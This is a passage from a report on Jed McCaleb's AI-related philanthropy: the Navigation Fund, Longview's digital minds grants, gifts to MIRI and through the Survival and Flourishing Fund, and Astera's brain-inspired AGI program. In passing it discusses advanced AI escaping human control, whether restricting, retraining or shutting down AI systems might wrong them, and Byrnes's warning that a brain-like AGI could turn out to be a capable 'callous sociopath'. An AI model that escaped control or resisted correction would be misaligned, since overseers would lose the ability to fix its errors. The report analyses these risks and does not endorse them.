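Longview ran a second round in 2026 under a new name, "digital minds", with a deadline of 24 July. Its *Request for Proposals* was more generous than the first, with typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million and a top annual payment for research fellows raised to $150,000. Longview also asked for work on newer questions, such as whether letting AI models end distressing conversations, as Anthropic does, has unintended risks.

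The 2026 call does not name the Navigation Fund, Astera or Macroscopic as a funder. Longview mentions "donors" who could approve extra resources for fellows but does not name them. The money may have come from Longview's private fund for digital minds. Manifund reports that Longview's private funds accept donors who give more than $100,000, and that the digital minds fund no longer has a working web page. Astera could be one of those donors without outsiders knowing.

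### Is AI sentience a distraction from AI safety?

AI safety is mainly about protecting people from AI systems, while much of the work on digital sentience is about whether those systems might themselves need protection from people. An AI system could be extremely dangerous without being sentient, and sentience wouldn't necessarily make it harmful.

But the two subjects can conflict. Developers try to keep AI systems safe by restricting, retraining and shutting them down, any of which might wrong a system that has interests. Longview also warns that "overzealous sympathy for AI models" could block efforts to reduce risk, and it warns of the opposite mistake of dismissing real evidence about what happens inside a model.

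Some research could help with both AI welfare and AI safety. If AI models can accurately report their internal states, those reports could provide evidence about their welfare and help people notice when a model has dangerous aims. Both fields would also benefit from learning that the reports are unreliable, if they are.

The case for funding work on AI sentience is largely that few people do it. Freitas-Groff put the number working on it full-time at a few dozen in 2025. He argued that society might soon create vast numbers of systems whose nature it does not understand, and that early decisions about how to treat them could be hard to reverse. The work could be valuable even if no AI system ever becomes sentient, because people may wrongly believe that their chatbots have feelings. Longview thinks this could harm them psychologically and financially.

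The case against funding sentience research is that the money and people could do more good in AI safety. The consortium wanted technically skilled applicants who already understood existential risk, and such people are also valuable to safety organizations. If advanced AI may soon escape human control, preventing that seems more urgent. Humans who stay in control can correct their mistakes about AI welfare later, which may be impossible if they lose control. Supporters of sentience research can answer that laws and habits are hard to change once industries depend on them, so corrections may come too late for the AI systems concerned.

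Longview built some protection against diversion into its process. It said it did not want to undermine organizations doing important work on other issues. It asked applicants what they would do without the money, which would help it spot someone about to leave a useful safety job.

The fund's grants for work on AI sentience are too small to divert much money from AI safety as a whole. Its grant to NYU was $5 million, while Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, gave the field $409 million in 2025. Within the Navigation Fund, however, every AI-related grant identifiable in its returns went to sentience, and the fund made the largest of them while its advertised AI safety program had nobody to run it. That doesn't prove that sentience grants replaced safety grants, because without the NYU gift the fund might have spent the $5 million on animals or climate,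 or kept it invested.

### AI and animals

The Navigation Fund's latest known AI funding is a 2026 contribution to a pooled fund for work on AI and animal advocacy. Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute also contributed. Applications closed on 30 April. The two organizers work at Animal Charity Evaluators and at Hive, a Navigation Fund farm animal grantee, but they ran the call in a personal capacity.

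The organizers believe AI could change the lives of billions of farm animals. One of their examples is precision livestock farming, which uses sensors and software to monitor animals and help manage them. It might catch illness early, or make it cheaper to keep even more animals in crowded sheds. AI could also speed up research on alternatives to meat, or help the industry farm more fish and insects.

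The call sought projects that give advocates AI tools and the skills to use them, build connections across the movement, or produce practical research for advocates and donors. It was not about controlling AI systems. The organizers thought they could spend about $500,000 well and were looking for up to $200,000 more, so the three donors had probably put in around $300,000. The organizers called the project experimental and gave priority to proposals that would teach the movement something, because many funders, themselves included, were still learning what works.

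## McCaleb's AI giving outside the fund: donor lists and the Astera Institute

Jed McCaleb began giving to AI safety almost ten years before the Navigation Fund announced a program for it. Many of these gifts appear on public donor lists, which makes them easier to trace than the fund's own grants, but the known amounts total little more than $1 million. He has committed far more through the Astera Institute, mostly for attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

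### Gifts to MIRI and OpenAI

In January 2014 McCaleb gave XRP worth roughly $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. It was the largest single gift MIRI had received, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, had asked McCaleb for advice on accepting donations in XRP and learned that McCaleb was already considering one. At the price CoinDesk reported, about two cents per XRP, the gift was about 25 million XRP. MIRI sold part of it and kept "a significant chunk" as an investment. It planned to hire mathematicians to work on how a self-improving AI could stay friendly to people.

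McCaleb also became an adviser to MIRI. He explained his support in *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, a guest post for one of its winter fundraisers, probably in 2015. He wrote that human-level AI would come much sooner than people imagined and could transform the world for better or worse. People would therefore need ways to check AI systems' goals and decisions, which MIRI was working on. He also liked that MIRI was a nonprofit, because he thought research free from "profit obligations" would be safer and more neutral. He did not explain why he expected MIRI's mathematical approach to succeed.

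MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026, credits McCaleb with $773,137. He may have paid less, since MIRI's totals include matching money that a donor's gifts attracted. He ranks seventh among donors who have given at least $500 in the past five years, behind Open Philanthropy at $15.9 million and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, at $5.4 million. Because that threshold is so low, his rank is weak evidence of how much he gives now.

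OpenAI (2018) named McCaleb as a new donor in February 2018 but did not say how much he gave. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and wanted the money for staff and for the computing power needed to make "consequential breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", so the gift supported building AI at least as much as making it safe.

His gift may also have been fairly small. OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, and the news update *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* does not list McCaleb among that year's major donors. But it does list Fidelity Charitable, which sponsors donor-advised funds, so a large gift from him could be included under that name.

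### Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In 2020 and 2021 McCaleb gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps a few wealthy donors choose among applicants working on humanity's long-term survival. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes its method as a simulation. A panel of "recommenders" reads the applications and estimates how valuable each additional dollar to a group would be. The first $100,000 might be very valuable and the next much less so. An algorithm then takes turns among the recommenders, giving each one's share of the money to the groups where that person thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The funders decide how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. The method favors a group that one recommender is excited about over a group that everyone finds acceptable.

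The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public grants table lists 23 grants from McCaleb, totaling $993,000. They are grouped below by the recipients' main line of work.

| Main work | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk and policy | MIRI $40,000; The Future Society $30,000; AI Impacts $20,000 | Center for Human-Compatible AI $250,000; AI Impacts $82,000; Centre for the Governance of AI $17,000 |
| Global catastrophic risks | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative $56,000; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute $50,000; Future of Life Institute $10,000; Future of Humanity Foundation $10,000 | Future of Humanity Institute $17,000; Stanford Existential Risks Initiative $14,000 |
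| Forums, careers and reasoning | LessWrong $30,000; 80,000 Hours $30,000; Center for Applied Rationality $23,000; Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute $20,000 | Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research $21,000 |
| Mathematics, science, education and other | Topos Institute $144,000; The Roots of Progress $14,000; RadicalxChange $13,000; Metamorphic Group $10,000 | New Science $51,000; Expii $41,000 |
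| **Total** | **$500,000** | **$493,000** |

The groups that work mainly on AI received $439,000, less than half of the total. More than half of the $439,000 was a single grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

McCaleb's grants totaled exactly $250,000 in three of the four rounds and $243,000 in the other, so he seems to have set aside about $250,000 per round. The main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $8.9 million in the last of these rounds. Because the recommenders did much of the choosing, the table is better evidence of how much McCaleb was willing to give than of which groups he liked best.

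McCaleb does not appear in the table after 2021. The named funders in late 2023 were Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Tallinn as the only named funder in the main 2024 round, and he was the only one again in 2025. McCaleb may have preferred to give through his own organizations, since Astera was growing and the organization that became the Navigation Fund was formed in 2022.

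### Astera's early AI work

Astera's first AGI project was Obelisk, a team that took ideas from neuroscience. Astera's *AGI Program*, a page from 2025, lists three problems the team was working on: how an AI system can keep adapting as its surroundings change, how it can work out which of many earlier actions earned a rare reward, and how higher-level planning arises. The team measured its progress on tasks where people still did much better than the best AI. It did not have to raise money, make a profit or publish its results.

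Astera also supports Randall O'Reilly, the former Navigation Fund board member, as a long-term fellow. He builds computer models of how different parts of the brain learn.

Astera made a more commercial investment in 2023, when it led a $200 million round in Imbue, a San Francisco company building AI agents that carry out complex tasks on their own. McCaleb had known the founders for nearly a decade and had been the largest investor in the company's previous round. Imbue had about 20 employees and no public product, but the deal valued it at more than $1 billion. Konrad and Cai reported in the Forbes article *AI Research Lab Imbue Nabs $200 Million To Build AI 'Agents'* that several investors doubted the team's credentials. The amount Astera invested is not public.

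McCaleb told Forbes that he wanted "venture-style" returns from Imbue in the long run, though he had earlier praised MIRI for being free of the profit motive. Astera says it treats grants and investments as a continuum. According to Astera's *Foundation*, a grant loses all of its capital every time, while an investment sometimes returns money that Astera can spend again. That is a reasonable way to stretch a budget, but it doesn't address McCaleb's earlier concern about how the need for profit affects research.

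Astera has also supported some AI safety work. Around 2022 it hired Steve Byrnes, a physicist who taught himself neuroscience to study how an AGI that works like a human brain could be made safe. He was still an Astera fellow in November 2026.

Astera's *AI Safety* calls the research group Simplex its "largest effort" in that area. Simplex works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It looks for geometric patterns in how neural networks organize information and is now trying to apply its methods to the most advanced models. Other safety donors also seem to value the work. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $647,000 for a group of the same name. Astera doesn't publish what it pays Byrnes or Simplex. Its safety page also leaves out the AI sentience research that Astera took over from the Navigation Fund.

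### More than $1 billion for brain-inspired AI

In February 2026 Astera narrowed its focus to intelligence and the use of AI in the life sciences. McCaleb and Chou wrote that they wanted technical teams to run like startups, with the foundation providing long-term money and handling administration. McCaleb became chief executive of the neuroscience and AGI divisions, and Chou became president of the foundation.

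Two days later Astera announced that Dileep George would lead its AGI research. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier co-founded Vicarious, an AI company known for software that solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. He works alongside Doris Tsao, who leads the neuroscience division and is known for research on how the brain produces perception. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the AGI work "over $1 billion in committed resources over the coming decade".

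Forbes reported a month later that McCaleb had pledged another $600 million for neuroscience. Together the two commitments equal about 41% of his estimated fortune. According to the copy of the article on QOSHE, the neuroscientists plan to record the brain activity of mice during simple tasks, and later to work with monkeys and people. They hope to use what they learn to design AI, which would then suggest new experiments. They talk about writing information into brains as well as reading it out.

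That last ambition fits Astera's view of the future. In its March 2026 page *Neuro & AGI*, the institute warned of "a real risk that [AI] could destroy what humans care about". It added that even if things go well, people will have to change to "remain relevant", and that it wants to help them do so.

### McCaleb's case that brain-like AI would be safer

McCaleb bases his argument on the limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its main rivals. He thinks they capture one part of intelligence, prediction, but lack planning, decision-making and motivation. They also need enormous amounts of data to learn things people pick up from a few examples.

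On safety, he argues that nobody can reliably tell why a transformer made a particular decision, which makes its failures hard to predict. He adds that nobody knows how to keep its goals in line with human values in situations unlike its training. Companies keep making these models bigger anyway, and McCaleb fears that the field could get stuck improving one design while better ones go unexplored.

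The brain shows that another design is possible. It plans, it learns continuously, and Astera's *Neuro-AI* points out that it runs on about as much power as a lightbulb. McCaleb told Forbes that if AI worked more like a brain, "there's a better chance we can understand it", whereas today's approach may produce something "very alien". People could monitor and steer an AI system they understood, which should make it safer.

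The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a brain-like AI would be understandable. Neuroscientists can't yet explain a person's decision by examining their brain, which is partly why Astera is spending $600 million on neuroscience. A brain-like AI would be easier to study than a living brain, because researchers could record everything that happened inside it. But researchers can already do that with transformers, which are still hard to understand.

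Byrnes, whom Astera pays, raises some of the most useful objections. In a 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he said he thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during a person's life, much as an artificial neural network learns in training. If so, copying the brain's learning method might produce another large, tangled network that nobody designed in detail.

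Continual learning could make matters worse, because the AI system would keep changing and an inspection could soon be out of date. According to a summary posted with *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the latest edition of Byrnes's book-length introduction to the subject, he thinks interpretability is not enough on its own because of continual learning, the scale of the systems and competition between developers. Yet continual learning is one of the main abilities Astera hopes to build.

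Byrnes also disagrees with McCaleb about what matters most. McCaleb lists motivation among the things transformers lack, while Byrnes considers it the central danger of brain-like AGI. He thinks people's motives depend on a second, smaller part of the brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which makes eating pleasant when a person is hungry and contributes to compassion. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write their own version of this reward system. Byrnes says nobody knows what to write, and that a bad choice could produce something like a "callous sociopath" more capable than any human. The abstract of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* likewise describes the safe use of brain-like AGI as an open technical problem.

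One way to judge Astera's neuroscience is to compare how much it helps with safety and how much it helps people build AGI. Byrnes studies the origins of compassion and norm-following because he thinks this helps with safety without doing much to help anyone build AGI. Astera's larger programs concentrate on perception, planning and efficient learning, which are much more useful for building it. They could still help with safety, but they also bring AGI closer while nobody knows how to design its motives.

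Byrnes would "much prefer later to sooner" for the arrival of AGI. He avoids explaining in public what he thinks transformers lack, in case he is right and the explanation helps someone build AGI. McCaleb wants to "accelerate the development of safe, efficient and aligned AGI" and to share the research openly. Astera says it will weigh the risks before releasing code or results, but it has not published a test for deciding what to hold back.

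Astera's best reply is that learning about the risks is valuable whatever the answer. Other developers could switch to brain-like AI if it proves safer and avoid it if it proves more dangerous. Byrnes himself expects someone to build brain-like AGI eventually, so it may be better for people who worry about the dangers to build it first. But a warning only helps if others heed it, and a design that was both dangerous and highly capable would attract developers as well as alarm them, especially if Astera had already published the key ideas.

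### What transformers did next

McCaleb's claim about planning soon looked out of date. In September 2026, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has no connection with Astera, scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. The test puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions, and the agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

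The difference between the two scores matters for McCaleb's argument because OpenAI's model went from 62.7% to almost 100% with a better way to retain its own work, not a brain-inspired redesign. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was impressed enough by the model to say of AGI, "I do think we're there", though he didn't define the term.

Much of McCaleb's critique still applies despite the test results. Succeeding in short games doesn't show that a model can pursue a plan for months or keep learning for years, and a high score doesn't make the model easier to understand. His concern about opacity is more pressing if opaque systems are becoming this capable.

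But the result does weaken the case for Astera's program as a route to safety. Astera has planned a decade of work. If transformers reach AGI well before that work ends, a safer alternative may arrive too late to replace them, though research on understanding intelligent systems could still be useful. The idea that alternatives to transformers lack funding is also less convincing than it was. Forbes noted that AMI, a company founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to build AI that models the world, had recently raised $1 billion.

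### How McCaleb compares with other funders

McCaleb's documented gifts for AI safety total $1.1 million to $1.2 million, counting MIRI's figure and the AI grants he made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The range allows for double counting, because MIRI received the money for AI Impacts as well as its own grant and may have included both in its figure. Adding all his other grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund would raise the total to at most $1.8 million. Neither total includes his gift to OpenAI or Astera's support for Byrnes and Simplex, because those amounts are unknown.

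| Funder | Amount | Period and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million (Manifund's estimate) | AI safety, 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | All recommended grants, 2025 |
| McCaleb | $1.1–1.2 million | Documented AI safety gifts, 2014–2021 |
| Astera Institute | More than $1 billion | Building AGI, over a decade from 2026 |
| McCaleb, through Astera | $600 million | Neuroscience, pledged by 2026 |

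If Manifund's estimate is right, Coefficient Giving spent about as much on AI safety each day in 2025 as McCaleb is known to have given in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also growing quickly. Its 2025 total was well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and it expects to distribute $63.6 million in its main 2026 round. Some of the new money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, so the two funders' totals may overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports work outside AI safety, and its recent recipients include groups working on longevity and on feeding people after a global disaster.

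Astera's AGI budget shouldn't be counted with these grants, even though McCaleb hopes the work will make AI safer. Its AI division measures progress on tasks that people do better than today's AI, which tests ability rather than safety. If a tenth of the budget went to safety research, that would be about $10 million a year, enough to make McCaleb a significant funder of the field. Astera has not published a breakdown showing the actual share.
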